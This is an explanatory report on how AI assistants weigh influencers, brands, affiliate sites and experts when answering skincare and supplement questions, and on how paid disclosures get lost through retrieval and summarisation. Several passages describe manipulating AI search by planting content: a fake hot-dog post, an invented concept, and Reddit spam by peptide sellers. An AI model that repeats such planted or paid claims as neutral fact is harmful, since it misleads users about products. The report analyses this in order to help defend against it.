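# How AI assistants should judge and convey source authority in influencer-saturated domains

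## Why expertise is hard to recognise in skincare, supplements and fitness

AI assistants are programs such as ChatGPT and Gemini that answer questions in ordinary language. People use them for advice on skincare, food supplements and exercise. In these fields, a large part of the public advice comes from people who earn money when somebody follows it, including many of those who know the subject best. An assistant that draws on this material has to decide, openly or by default, how much source authority each person has. Source authority is how much a source's claim should count as a reason to believe it, on a given question. It varies with the question, so a surgeon who repairs knees has a great deal of source authority on knees and rather little on face serums.

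A typical question is "Should I take collagen for my skin?" Collagen is a protein that gives skin much of its firmness, and companies sell it as powders, capsules and drinks. It ranked 13th in popularity when ConsumerLab, a company that tests supplements, surveyed its newsletter readers in late 2025.

At least six kinds of source answer the question of whether a supplement powder is worth buying, and all six can appear on one page of search results. A dermatologist has treated thousands of patients but may also sell products. The brand employs chemists who know exactly what the powder contains, but it has no reason to publish advice against buying it. An affiliate review site ranks ten powders and takes a commission on each sale through its links. A sponsored creator is paid to use the powder on camera. An enthusiast reads the studies in the evenings, unpaid. Users on a forum describe what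 happened to their nails when they took it.

### Why using the product does not settle the matter

With most goods, buyers eventually find out whether a recommendation was bad. They can judge a jacket in the shop and a restaurant after the meal. The quality of credence goods, a term Darby and Karni (1973) introduced in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, can stay unclear even after use. A later article, *The Economics of Credence Goods*, gives repairs, medical treatment and a taxi ride in an unknown city as examples, and describes two degrees of the problem. A buyer may know how she feels afterwards but not whether she bought what she needed, or she may be unable even to observe which quality she received. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) remark in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* that paying the bill does not end the buyer's worry.

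Someone who takes collagen powder for three months and likes the result cannot tell whether her skin needed it, or whether the tub held what the label promised. *When Diet Trends Go Viral* (Parga and Coven, 2025), a review of skin problems linked to diets and supplements, reports that many beauty supplements contain far more selenium than their labels state, and too much selenium makes hair fall out.

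In economists' standard example, an expert inspects a car or a patient and then sells the remedy. An influencer diagnoses a whole audience without inspecting anyone ("after 25 your skin stops making enough"), but has the same incentive because the influencer also sells the remedy.

Three months of personal experience with a product is some evidence of whether it works, but weaker evidence than people suppose. Skin changes slowly, and it also changes with the season, hormones, sleep and anything else the person started that month. People tend to buy a remedy when their problem is at its worst, and it often improves on its own after that. Expectation adds a placebo effect, which can be largest when people judge their own results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people in a bad spell of acne buy a serum that does nothing, and that 400 of them have clearer skin two months later. If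 a tenth of those 400 write a review and hardly any of the other 600 do, the product page will have 40 sincere reviews from people who believe the serum worked. Similarly, beginners in fitness get stronger on almost any programme, and some of them credit the powder they drank before training.

User reports are still good evidence on anything a user can perceive directly. Forty strangers' reports may well be more reliable than one expert's opinion on whether a cream stings or a protein powder tastes chalky.

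### What the law requires before sale

A firm must show regulators evidence that a new prescription drug is safe and effective before selling it. Supplements and cosmetics face lighter rules in the United States and Europe.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Supplements | No approval by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before sale. The maker answers for safety, and must notify the FDA in advance of certain new ingredients. | No general approval. Many member states require notification. Novel ingredients need authorisation, and health claims must come from an approved list. |
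| Cosmetics | No approval, except for most colour additives. A law of 2022 obliges most firms to list their products with the FDA and to keep evidence of safety. | No general approval. A responsible person in the EU must obtain a safety assessment and enter the product in an EU database before sale. |

Authorities in both places can act against unsafe goods and misleading claims, but mostly after the goods are on sale. Kikuchi and Kennedy (2026) note in *About 8 in 10 Americans take supplements* that the FDA does not approve supplements, and Parga and Coven add that most other countries also require no review of a supplement's safety or efficacy before sale. The United States still had no full register of supplements in January 2026, when the trade magazine Vitamin Retailer reported that Senator Dick Durbin had reintroduced a bill to create one.

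The EU's list of health claims is the nearest thing to a test of whether a supplement works, but it covers what firms may say about an ingredient, not whether the product works. For example, a firm may state that vitamin C contributes to normal collagen formation for the normal function of skin. A collagen powder with enough added vitamin C can therefore legally carry a claim about skin that is based only on the vitamin C.

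As a result, a buyer has to rely far more on the person recommending collagen than on the person recommending a licensed drug, because for the drug she can rely on the regulator's review.

### Competence and motivation

A speaker can mislead people because they don't know the truth or because they have a reason not to tell it. Psychologists took some time to separate the two. In 1951 Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students identical articles attributed to different sources. One article, on whether shops should go on selling antihistamines without a prescription, was attributed to either a medical journal or a mass-market picture magazine. Readers moved further towards the article's view when the source was more credible. Four weeks later this difference had disappeared, apparently because readers remembered the argument but no longer connected it with its source.

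The experiment could not show which quality of the journal had persuaded them, since its editors presumably know more about drugs and also have less to gain from a sensational story. In 1953, Hovland, Irving Janis and Harold Kelley divided credibility into expertness and trustworthiness. *Epistemic Vigilance*, a 2010 paper by Dan Sperber and colleagues, similarly argues that a reliable informant must be both competent, so that she has genuine information, and benevolent, so that she means to share it. The simplest names for these two qualities are competence and motivation.

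Epistemic vigilance is the evaluation people do before they accept what others tell them. They assess the speaker and compare the claim with what they already believe. In *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, Kubsch (2026) applies the idea to AI and borrows two quantities from signal detection theory. Sensitivity is how well a person distinguishes sound information from unsound, and the criterion is where she sets her level of trust. If five of ten claims about serums are sound, a reader who disbelieves all ten after learning that influencers take money has changed only her criterion. She avoids the five unsound claims but also rejects the five sound ones, and she is no better at telling them apart.

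In skincare, supplements and fitness, people who know the subject often also have a financial interest in it. A salaried hospital pharmacist, by contrast, earns the same whichever painkiller she suggests, so a buyer need not worry much about her motivation. A material connection is a payment, free product, commission, ownership stake or other tie between a speaker and a seller that could affect the speaker's credibility. A dermatologist who sells her own serum has such a connection. She is an expert with a stake, meaning someone who has relevant training and also earns money from the product or category under discussion.

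*Moms, Coaches, Doctors, Entrepreneurs* (Stocking, Widjaya and colleagues, 2026) covers 6,828 health and wellness influencers, nearly all with at least 100,000 followers on one platform. In their profiles, 41% described themselves as health professionals, 31% as coaches and 28% as entrepreneurs, with overlaps, while 16% gave no background. The entrepreneurs typically mentioned a studio or medical practice they owned, or products and treatments they offered. These are self-descriptions, and "health professional" here includes massage therapists and naturopaths. Doctors, dentists, nurses and others in conventional medicine made up only 17% of the influencers. Real specialists do reach very large audiences. The Star's *Who are you getting your health advice from?* (2026) lists the dermatologist Muneeb Shah among the influencers with the biggest followings. The same article quotes Galen Stocking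 as saying that those who stated no qualification "didn't need to establish that kind of credibility" to grow.

*Social Media Marketing of Non-Evidence-Based Women's Health Interventions* (Nickel, Copp and colleagues, 2025) describes influencers who own health brands or receive significant financial incentives to affirm a brand's health claims. Its examples include Gwyneth Paltrow's Goop and Kourtney Kardashian's Lemme probiotics, which, according to the paper, sell well without robust evidence of benefit. An influencer's financial ties make her endorsement weaker evidence that a product works, though they don't make it false, because she would have a reason to endorse the product whether or not it worked.

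Buyers cannot reliably decide whom to trust by credentials alone or by financial interests alone. A buyer who trusts every credential will trust a dermatologist most on the serum she has a financial interest in, where her judgement is least independent. Ignoring everyone with a financial interest means losing that dermatologist's advice on every other subject, along with the advice of formulation chemists, and relying on forum posts. Disclosure laws, which require speakers to tell their audience about material connections, help when speakers obey them, but the audience must still decide how far to discount what the speaker said.

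### How an assistant produces an answer

Part of any answer an AI assistant gives comes from training. Developers adjust a language model's internal numbers until it predicts the next word well across an enormous quantity of text, then train it further to answer questions helpfully. The finished model is a very large set of numbers and does not include a store of the original documents. If thousands of pages have stated that collagen plumps the skin, the model will tend to repeat the claim fluently, but it usually cannot determine whether the claim came from journal articles or shop listings.

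The other part comes from retrieval, in which an assistant fetches web pages or transcripts and adds them to its input before answering. In rough outline, the software turns the collagen question into one or more search queries, and a search engine returns a ranked list of pages. The software selects some of them, often cuts them into passages, and places the passages beside the user's question. The model then answers from those passages and its training, frequently with links. Assistants do not retrieve for every question, and an answer from training alone can look much the same to the user.

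Retrieval makes it possible to see where a claim came from, which training mostly does not. But much of the judging then depends on the system that ranks and cuts the pages, because an assistant can't use a study the search didn't return to correct an advertisement it did. The assistant then merges the six sources into one voice, so a dermatologist's caution, a brand's promise and a forum's enthusiasm may share a single even-tempered paragraph. The user loses many of the cues on the original pages, such as the shop button, the discount code and the breathless tone, and Kubsch observes that fluent, confident prose from a machine reads as trustworthy whether or not it is.

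### How many people ask

In February 2026, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults for *Americans and AI 2026* and found that about half used chatbots, while six in ten read the AI summaries at the top of search results. People who never open a chatbot may still read a machine-written answer about collagen. In the same survey, 20% of all adults said they ever use chatbots for diet and fitness information, the same share as for medical advice (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*).

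Reported chatbot use is higher when survey questions cover health more broadly. In June 2026, 34% of adults said they used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). The share was 44% among adults under 30 and 17% among those 65 and older. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reports a similar figure, 32%, for use in the past year.

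Supplements could prompt even more questions, since 78% of American adults take at least one, according to Kikuchi and Kennedy. The evidence on skincare questions is poor. The radio station WAPE (2026) reported that 32% of 1,238 American women already use AI for skincare or body-care advice, but the figure is hard to use because the station named neither the survey's sponsor nor its method.

In the June survey, 47% of people who used chatbots for health information called the information extremely or very helpful, and another 48% called it somewhat helpful. These ratings are weak evidence of quality, because advice about a credence good is itself close to a credence good. A user who cannot tell whether the collagen worked has no way to judge whether the advice to buy it was sound. Kubsch cites an audit in which physicians judged between 5% and 13% of public chatbots' answers to patients'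 medical questions unsafe.

People have reason to want help judging sources. In an April 2026 report, Pew Research Center (2026) found that most Americans come across conflicting health information, and that 54% find it at least somewhat difficult to know which to trust when this happens.

### Three ways the judging can go wrong

An assistant launders paid content when it repeats a paid claim as its own neutral statement, without the disclosure. For example, a creator's video promoting collagen carries the word "ad" in one corner, but the assistant's answer says only that collagen "is popular for improving skin elasticity". The assistant can detach a claim from its source in one sentence, whereas Hovland and Weiss's readers took up to four weeks to do so.

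An assistant may also defer to popularity. Two hundred pages recommending the same powder provide little more reason to buy it than one page would if most of them are rewrites of one press release or come from publishers who earn commission from the same brand. A single dull page from a dermatology department may deserve more weight than all of them.

Even if assistants became good at all this, there would still be a risk in having them judge the credibility of real people and firms for a very large audience without accountability. A doctor can lose their licence, and a magazine publishes its rankings where rivals can read them and complain. Conversations with an assistant are private, so a small cosmetics firm may never find out that the model routinely discounts its chemist's views, and a user who asks about collagen can't know whether a neighbour who asked the same question was given different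 experts' views.

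## How paid content reaches an answer and loses its label

A paid claim usually passes through several people and programs before an assistant repeats it. The information about who paid can disappear at any of these steps, often without anyone meaning to hide it. Suppose a company pays a creator $5,000 to say in a video that its collagen powder gives "firmer skin in eight weeks".

### From the brief to the transcript

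The company starts by writing a brief that tells the creator what to cover and includes the fee, a discount code and the sentence about eight weeks. Viewers never see the brief, so someone who notices the word "ad" learns that the company paid but not that it wrote that sentence. Marketers now write sponsored scripts for assistants as well as viewers. Digiday, a marketing trade publication, reports that the agency Brainlabs advises clients to treat creators' scripts as search copy and embed "key brand identifiers" in them.

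The creator then makes the video and discloses the payment, as the law in many countries requires. She might say it aloud ("thanks to the company for sponsoring this video"), type it in the description, put the word "ad" in a corner of the picture or switch on the platform's own label. Any of these can work for a human viewer, but a transcript contains only the speech, so it includes the disclosure only if she said it aloud.

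Even a spoken disclosure can be lost, because retrieval software often cuts a long transcript into passages. If the creator thanks her sponsor in the first minute and describes her skin in the eighth, the assistant may receive only the passage about her skin. Some models can process video images and could in principle read the label, but the marketers in Digiday's article describe transcripts as the part assistants take in. The video's metadata, the descriptive data stored with it, doesn't have to include the partnership either.

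Jessica Finch of Brainlabs told Digiday that crawlers, the programs that collect web content for AI systems, filter out standard advertisements but rely heavily on the story a creator tells in the transcript. She called this good news for search marketing. This is one agency's account, and no published study seems to measure how many sponsored transcripts reach assistants without a disclosure.

### From the "best of" list to the recommendation

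Next, a writer at a review site compiles "The 10 best collagen powders". She writes that "creators report firmer skin in eight weeks" and links to the video. A notice at the top of her page discloses the site's commission but not the creator's fee. Even that notice may not reach the assistant, because software that extracts a page's main text often discards banners and footers.

When a user asks about collagen, the retrieval system looks for text that fits the question. *What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) analyzed 158,099 answers to commercial questions, collected over two 90-day periods, and compared pages within the same website. Assistants cited a page more often when its title and paragraphs matched the questions people asked. A paragraph that directly answers "does collagen firm the skin?" has this advantage whether or not a company paid for it.

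The user then sees only a few of the pages the search found. In September 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, sent 117 real product questions to ChatGPT through its API, the connection software developers use. On average, the search returned 37 pages per answer, and the answer cited three. The researchers could not tell whether the other 34 had influenced the answer. In the collagen case, the assistant might cite the list but not the video, so the user would need two clicks to reach the word "ad".

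The model writes its summary from the transcript, the list and the company's product page. All three contain the company's sentence about eight weeks, so the summary may well read "many users report firmer skin after about eight weeks", which presents one company's claim as the experience of many users.

Finally, the assistant may recommend the powder as its own choice. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also tested the consumer versions and found that ChatGPT expressed a first-person preference ("my pick") in 79% of the answers that recommended a product. Gemini did so in 7%, and AI Overviews, the AI summaries in Google's search results, in 2%. A user who reads "my pick" has no reason to suspect that the creator was paid to promote the powder.

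An assistant can also name a brand without any of these steps. Chen and Koudas found that 46% of brand mentions by ChatGPT, running GPT-5.4 nano, had no supporting page. Those brands apparently came from the model's training. When an assistant recommends a powder this way, the user has no page to check for a disclosure.

### Which sources assistants cite

It is hard to establish how often assistants rely on videos, forums or review sites, because most counts come from firms that sell marketing services or software. These firms have their own material connection, since a brand that believes YouTube influences AI answers is more likely to buy help with YouTube. For example, Hello Partner reports that the agency Jellyfish published its count of YouTube creators while launching new tools for analysing creators.

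Semrush, which sells marketing software, analysed more than 150,000 citations in June 2025, and Nana Bianca's *Ranked* reproduces the results. Axios' *Brands turn to Reddit as AI makes it impossible to ignore* (2025) gives a figure from the search analytics company Ahrefs. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) gives two figures from the tracking firm Promptwatch. The BrightEdge figure comes from Digiday, and the Jellyfish figure comes from *YouTube creator content now appears in 25% of AI chatbot responses*.

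| Who counted | When | What the percentage describes | Reddit | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semrush | June 2025 | "Citation frequency" across AI models | 40.1% | 23.5% |
| Ahrefs | 2025 | AI Overviews that cite the site | 5.5% | not given |
| BrightEdge | 2026 | AI Overviews that cite the site | not given | 29.5% |
| Jellyfish | 2026 | Chatbot answers that refer to YouTube creators | not given | over 25% |
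| Promptwatch | July to early August 2026 | Share of all ChatGPT Search citations | 3.83% | not given |
| Promptwatch | mid-August 2026 | Share of all ChatGPT Search citations | 0.52% | not given |
| Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues | September 2026 | AI Overviews with sources, product questions only | 35.0% | 30.0% |
| Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues | September 2026 | Gemini answers with sources, product questions only | 8.0% | 6.9% |

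Much of the disagreement comes from the units. A site's share of all citations is far smaller than the share of answers that cite it at least once. Semrush's top four sites add up to 113%, so its percentages cannot be shares of all citations, although they look like it in the ranking. The results also depend on the questions, since asking what to buy probably brings up more Reddit threads than asking about tax. The figures go out of date quickly, too. Promptwatch recorded an 86% fall in Reddit's share of ChatGPT citations within about a week.

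Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues have the better evidence on shopping, because they used questions real people had typed, repeated each one three times and described their method in full. Editorial and review sites made up 57% of the domains ChatGPT displayed and 45% of Gemini's, but only 25% of those in AI Overviews, where forums and social media made up 22%, retailers 18% and manufacturers 16%. The researchers call this breakdown exploratory because an AI model sorted the sites into types and they checked only a sample. ChatGPT displayed TechRadar and Tom's Guide most often, and both earn commission on purchases made through their links.

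The audit also casts doubt on other counts. For the same question, ChatGPT and Gemini shared on average only 5.4% of the domains they displayed. YouTube was 44 percentage points more likely to appear when the researchers used Gemini's API than when they used the consumer version. A firm that collects its data through an API could therefore overstate how often YouTube appears for ordinary users.

Academic results differ as well. Chen (2025), in *Generative Engine Optimization*, found that AI search strongly favoured "earned media" (coverage by third parties) over brands' own pages and social media. In the later study of home internet services by Chen and Koudas, 64% of ChatGPT's citations went to the providers' own websites, while 83% of Gemini's went to third parties. The mix seems to depend on the market and the assistant. None of these studies focused on skincare or supplements, and none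 separated sponsored videos from unsponsored ones. Paid videos could therefore make up a large or small share of the more than one million YouTube videos that Jellyfish counted as cited each day in the United States for consumer packaged goods, a category that normally includes cosmetics.

### Writing for the assistant

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is the practice of shaping web content so that assistants retrieve it, cite it or name a brand. *Explaining GEO* (Rijo, 2026) reports that ChatGPT cited only 3.1% of 3,554 pages it had retrieved, which helps to explain why firms pay for advice on getting cited.

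Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, asked language models to explain their preferences among retrieved pages, turned the explanations into rules and rewrote pages to fit them. The models then made more use of the rewritten pages. But experiments of this kind start after retrieval, and a page gains nothing from better phrasing if the search never finds it.

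Chen and Koudas's results from the open web are less encouraging for the industry. Pages with a block of frequently asked questions received 18% more citations than pages without one, and pages with a summary box received 21% more. When they compared pages of the same website, neither difference was statistically significant. Popular websites use these features more and also get more citations for other reasons. For ChatGPT, the properties of a page explained 2.8% of the variation in citations within a website, while the engine's own search results explained 32%.

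Assistants can still be easy to mislead. In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a post on his own website about his supposed triumphs as a hot-dog eater. Within 24 hours Gemini, AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the claims, but Anthropic's Claude was not, according to Futurism. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes a more systematic test, in which researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools tend to cite. Four tools cited the concept within a week, but the researchers' attempts on other topics mostly failed.

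A likely reason is that nobody else had written about the invented concept or about Germain's hot dogs, so the search had nothing better to return. If that is right, a company would struggle to change what assistants tell people about collagen in general, because thousands of pages already discuss it. It could much more easily influence what they say about a name it coined for its own blend of ingredients. Cosmetics firms routinely coin such names, and for some time the only pages about a new name may come from the company and creators it has paid.

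Sellers already use such methods for health products. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reports that sellers of peptides, short chains of amino acids that some people take for fitness or recovery, spammed a Reddit forum for biohackers to influence ChatGPT and Google. Gizmodo describes how a cannabis gummy brand got AI tools to repeat its false claim that the product was "free from side effects". Google and other companies were working on the problem by May 2026, according to Cahier de Prépa's *Google's AI is being manipulated. The search giant is quietly fighting back*, which adapts a BBC article.

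*Marketing to the machines* (Purcell, 2026) relays a report that two established publishers, Time and Axios, now sell advertisers their own prominence in AI answers. Time's chief operating officer described a data product that the magazine never publishes on the web and called it "just marketing to the bots". Readers therefore could not check it for a disclosure.

### What summaries do to a review

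A summary can change how favourable a source sounds as well as drop its label. Alessa, Somane and colleagues at the University of California San Diego measured the change in tone in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025). They had models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews, then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, classify each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's classification differed from the original's in 26% of cases.

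That average combines a rate of about 30% for interviews with one of about 22% for product reviews. These rates come from per-model figures in an earlier version of the paper, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues' *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), and in their replies to peer reviewers. Some of the changes are probably classification errors, since GPT-4o-mini matched the customers' own star ratings only 92% of the time in a check of 500 reviews.

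The earlier version reports how summaries by GPT-3.5-turbo, two small Llama models and Phi-3-mini changed the sentiment of reviews. The most common change was from positive to neutral. Only about 4% of summaries turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one.

The researchers showed readers only those rare cases. They recruited 70 people to read either original reviews of products such as headsets and radios or summaries of those reviews. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, people said they would buy the product 84% of the time after reading the summary and 52% of the time after reading the original. The difference is 32 percentage points, or about 60% in relative terms, although the university describes it as customers being "32% more likely" to buy. Readers of the summaries were also willing to pay 4.5% more.

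The experiment shows that a summary with the wrong tone can strongly affect what people say they would buy. It does not show that AI summaries in general raise purchases by close to 32 points, because the researchers deliberately chose flawed summaries. They also had no human-written summaries for comparison, as one reviewer objected. The full study used six models, the four above plus Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-27B, all much less capable than the assistants of late 2026.

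*When Generative Artificial Intelligence Meets Human Reviews* (Wang, Tong and Dong, 2025) reports a field experiment on the travel site Trip.com in which AI summaries increased hotel bookings. Users also shifted from reading detailed reviews to looking at more hotels, and people who skip the original reviews will miss any disclosure in them. The increase in bookings could itself be harmless if the summaries simply helped people choose.

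### Should assistants use creators' videos at all?

Creators' videos often contain information available nowhere else. A creator who has used a sunscreen for a month can show that it leaves a white cast on dark skin or pills under make-up. Manufacturers rarely publish these details, and a clinical trial wouldn't record them. This is the main argument against having an assistant ignore creators, even if paid videos lose their labels easily.

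Some evidence suggests that assistants pick out useful videos. Jellyfish's research found that the more visible videos tended to come from niche experts with information-rich content rather than celebrities, according to Hello Partner. Jack Smyth of Brandtech told Digiday that models favoured videos of 10 to 20 minutes with fewer than 100,000 views. Both accounts come from people who sell marketing services, but they fit Chen and Koudas's finding that a close match to the question matters.

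A sponsored review can be as detailed as an independent one, because a company can put any amount of detail in its brief. The company can also pay a creator with 20,000 followers as easily as a celebrity, and the smaller audience may make the sponsored video look more like a private opinion. Once the label is gone, an assistant may be unable to tell a reviewer who bought the sunscreen herself from one whose script came from an agency.

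An assistant still shouldn't discard every video that carries a disclosure, because that would exclude creators who obey the law and keep those who hide their payments. It does better to use the video for what the creator could see or feel, look elsewhere for evidence that collagen firms the skin, and include the disclosure with anything it repeats from the video.

### Keeping the label attached

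A system can only pass on disclosures that somebody made, but it could lose far fewer of them than the process described above does. The transcript is the easiest place to start. A video platform knows which videos creators have declared as paid, and it could include this in the data it supplies to assistants. Software can also mark the segment in which a creator thanks a sponsor. Volunteers already mark such segments by hand for SponsorBlock, a browser extension that skips them. If the software then cuts the transcript into passages, it should copy the mark to every passage, so that a passage from eight minutes into the video still carries a disclosure made at the start.

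On a "best of" list, the links often show that the site earns a commission. Google asks websites to tag paid links in the page's code, and many affiliate links contain a code identifying who gets the commission. A retrieval system can read both even if it has dropped the disclosure at the top of the page, but it must do so before it cleans up the web addresses, which often removes tracking codes. It should flag affiliate links separately from sponsorships, because a site's commission and a creator's fee are different payments.

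The system should also follow the list's link to the video and record it as the origin of the sentence about eight weeks. Assistants have not been reliable at finding originals. In early 2025, Columbia Journalism Review asked eight AI search tools to identify news articles from extracts, and the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Following a link already on the page is an easier task.

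In the summary, each claim needs its own link, and the link should show any flag on its source. Gemini already attaches citations to specific parts of an answer, though Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that these covered a median of only 39% of the text. Telling the model to preserve the flags may not be enough. When Alessa and colleagues told Llama-3-8B not to alter the tone of product reviews, the share of summaries that altered it rose from 14.5% to 15.2%. It would be safer for ordinary software to print "paid promotion" beside the link, including when the assistant presents the powder as its own pick.

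## Finding out who is speaking and who paid them

Many paid posts never had a label for better software to preserve. An assistant answering the collagen question therefore has to work out who made each claim, what that person is in a position to know, and whether a seller pays them. Most speakers it comes across belong to one of eight kinds.

| Speaker | Well placed to know | Stands to gain |
|---|---|---|
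| Independent expert, such as a hospital dermatologist who sells nothing | What trials found, who should avoid a product, what else could cause the problem | Nothing from the sale, though attention can bring followers and patients |
| Expert with a stake, such as a dermatologist with her own serum | The same, and often how the company makes the product | A fee, a share of sales or a more valuable company |
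| Brand | The formula, complaints, its own unpublished tests | The profit on every sale |
| Affiliate publisher | Prices and the differences between many products | A commission when a reader buys through its links |
| Sponsored creator | Taste, texture, how the product looks on her | A fee, free products, the next contract |
| Unpaid enthusiast | Published studies, ingredient lists, changes to a formula | Status, and perhaps a paid deal later |
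| User community | Nuisances and side effects that many people notice | Nothing for most members, but sales for a seller posing as one |
| AI-generated persona | Nothing at first hand | Whatever its operator earns |

The same person can belong to different categories on different questions. A dermatologist who sells a serum is an expert with a stake when she discusses serums, an independent expert on whether a mole needs a biopsy, and not much of an expert on creatine. The categories also blur over time. GW Dermatology's *Science, Samples, and Social Media* describes dermatologists becoming influencers and consumer skincare brands coming to the profession's annual meeting seeking medical credibility.

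A speaker's financial interest can be narrower than it looks. An affiliate site that lists ten collagen powders may earn a commission on all ten, so it has only a modest reason to favour one of them. It has a much stronger reason to recommend buying some powder over none, and "best collagen powder" lists rarely include advice against buying any.

AI-generated personas are the newest category. Spiliopoulou (2026), in *Meet the AI Wellness Influencers Making Dubious Health Claims*, describes social media as flooded with AI influencers selling wellness to women. A persona has no nails, so its claim that "my nails stopped splitting" is not even weak evidence. An assistant that mistakes the post for a customer's report will give it too much weight.

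### What speakers have to disclose

The *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) explain how the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applies consumer protection law to recommendations. They count payments, free products, family ties, and the chance of winning a prize as material connections. The speaker must disclose a connection clearly if a significant minority of the audience would not expect it.

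Audience expectations depend on the setting. In one of the FTC's examples, a physician praises an anti-snoring product in a television advertisement. Viewers assume that he received a fee, so the advertisement need not mention it, but they would not assume that he owns part of the company or takes a percentage of sales, so it must disclose either. If the company pays him to post on social media instead, he has to disclose the connection, because his followers might take the post for an independent professional opinion.

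Some lawful advertising has no label. A podcast host who reads an obvious commercial does not have to say it is paid, because listeners can tell. An assistant that receives only three sentences from the middle of the transcript may not be able to tell that they are from an ad.

Under the Guides, a disclosure must also be difficult to miss, and on social media it should be unavoidable. A note on the creator's profile page or behind a link labelled "more" is not enough. A creator who makes a claim both on screen and aloud should disclose in both ways. If creators followed this rule, transcripts would contain far more disclosures than they do.

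A proper disclosure may still omit the size of the fee, because the FTC wants the audience to understand the nature of the connection but does not require complete details. An ordinary customer who buys a product and praises it has nothing to disclose. Some arrangements are deceptive even when disclosed, such as a review site selling places in its rankings or a manufacturer paying only for positive reviews.

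The Guides also apply to invented speakers. Crowell's *FTC Issues Long-Awaited Updates to the Endorsement Guides* notes that the draft revision extended the term "endorser" to virtual, fictional influencers, and the final text covers anyone who appears to be an individual. If an advertisement presents an endorser as a user of the product, the endorser must really have used it, which is hard for a fictional persona to do.

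The FTC has not revised the Guides since July 2023, but disputes over how to apply them have continued. Arnold & Porter's *Influencer Marketing Under the Microscope* (2025) reports two decisions by the National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's watchdog. In one, it required disclosure when a physician appeared without direct payment in posts by the diagnostics company Agendia, because she had a "closer-than-usual working relationship" with the firm. In the other, on dietary supplements, it found TikTok's "creator earns commission" tag inadequate. The FTC has also begun sending warning letters under a separate 2024 rule on fake and misleading reviews, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC Warning Letters Over Consumer Review Rule* (2026).

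In the United Kingdom, the advertising industry's code requires advertisements to be obviously identifiable as such, and consumer law separately prohibits hiding a commercial motive. Since April 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has allowed the Competition and Markets Authority to fine firms up to 10% of worldwide turnover without first going to court. KampaignLab's *Influencer Disclosure for Brands* (2026) notes that regulators in Britain, India and the United States hold brands responsible as well as creators. Foreign creators are harder to regulate. *Prescription Drug Promotion by Social Media Influencers* (Gell, Dave and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 12 articles and cited one from 2019 which noted that UK authorities lacked power over influencers abroad.

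EU law already obliges traders, including influencers who promote products commercially, to make their commercial intent clear. On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the directive behind this duty, and the 27 national versions of it, with a single regulation (the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026)). EU Internet Law &amp; Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) sets out what would change for influencers:

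- They would have to label each paid communication with the term "advertisement" or "commercial collaboration", and on online platforms use the platform's own declaration function.
- Brands would have to make sure, by contract or otherwise, that the influencers they use comply.
- The Commission could fine firms up to 6% of worldwide turnover for widespread infringements.

The proposal would also stop influencers from hiding the label among hashtags or presenting an advertisement as a personal experience, according to Ticinonews' *Stretta UE sugli influencer, stop alla pubblicità nascosta* (2026). Parliament and the member states have not yet taken positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after entering into force. For AI assistants, the fixed wording could matter more than the fines, because software can search for two standard terms, or read a platform's declaration, much more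 reliably than it can interpret "so grateful to my friends at" followed by a brand name.

### How often they disclose it

In the broadest check on compliance, the European Commission and the consumer authorities of 22 member states, Norway and Iceland examined 576 influencers and published the results in February 2024. The sweep covered beauty, food, fitness, fashion, lifestyle and travel (Osborne Clarke, 2024). Mondaq's *Huge Numbers of Influencers in Europe Routinely Flout Disclosure Rules Study Finds* reports that 97% posted commercial content but only 20% systematically labelled it, and that 38% did not use platform labels such as Instagram's "paid partnership". National authorities planned to contact 358 of the influencers for further investigation (Eunews, 2024).

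The 20% is a share of influencers, not of posts. An influencer who labelled nine out of ten advertisements would presumably not be counted in it, so the share of paid posts with a label could be much higher than 20%.

Researchers who count posts can rarely see the contracts. Dupuis, Musicus and colleagues (2025), in *How TikTok Influencers Disclose Food and Beverage Brand Partnerships*, collected up to 100 videos from each of the top 100 TikTok influencers in the United States in July 2022. Of 8,871 videos, 1,360 featured food or drink, and 648 of those showed a brand. They found no disclosure in 69% of the branded videos. But they could not tell which videos a company had paid for, and some influencers probably showed a product just because they liked it, so 69% is not the rate at which paid creators hide their payments.

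The other 31% includes videos that only tagged the brand, because the researchers counted a tag as a disclosure. A creator might tag a brand because it paid her, because she hopes it will, or because its fans may find the video. Only 30 videos used "#ad". Adding every other explicit sign of a deal, such as "#sponsored", a "partner" or "ambassador" hashtag or TikTok's own label, brings the total to at most 58 videos, or 9%. Just one creator mentioned a contract aloud, so transcripts of all 648 videos would have preserved only one explicit disclosure.

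Supplements rarely appear in this sample. In a follow-up, *How healthy are food and beverage products promoted by TikTok influencers?*, Dupuis, Musicus and colleagues (2026) counted 25 videos about them, mostly powders such as whey protein and greens, and noted that the supplement market may have grown since 2022.

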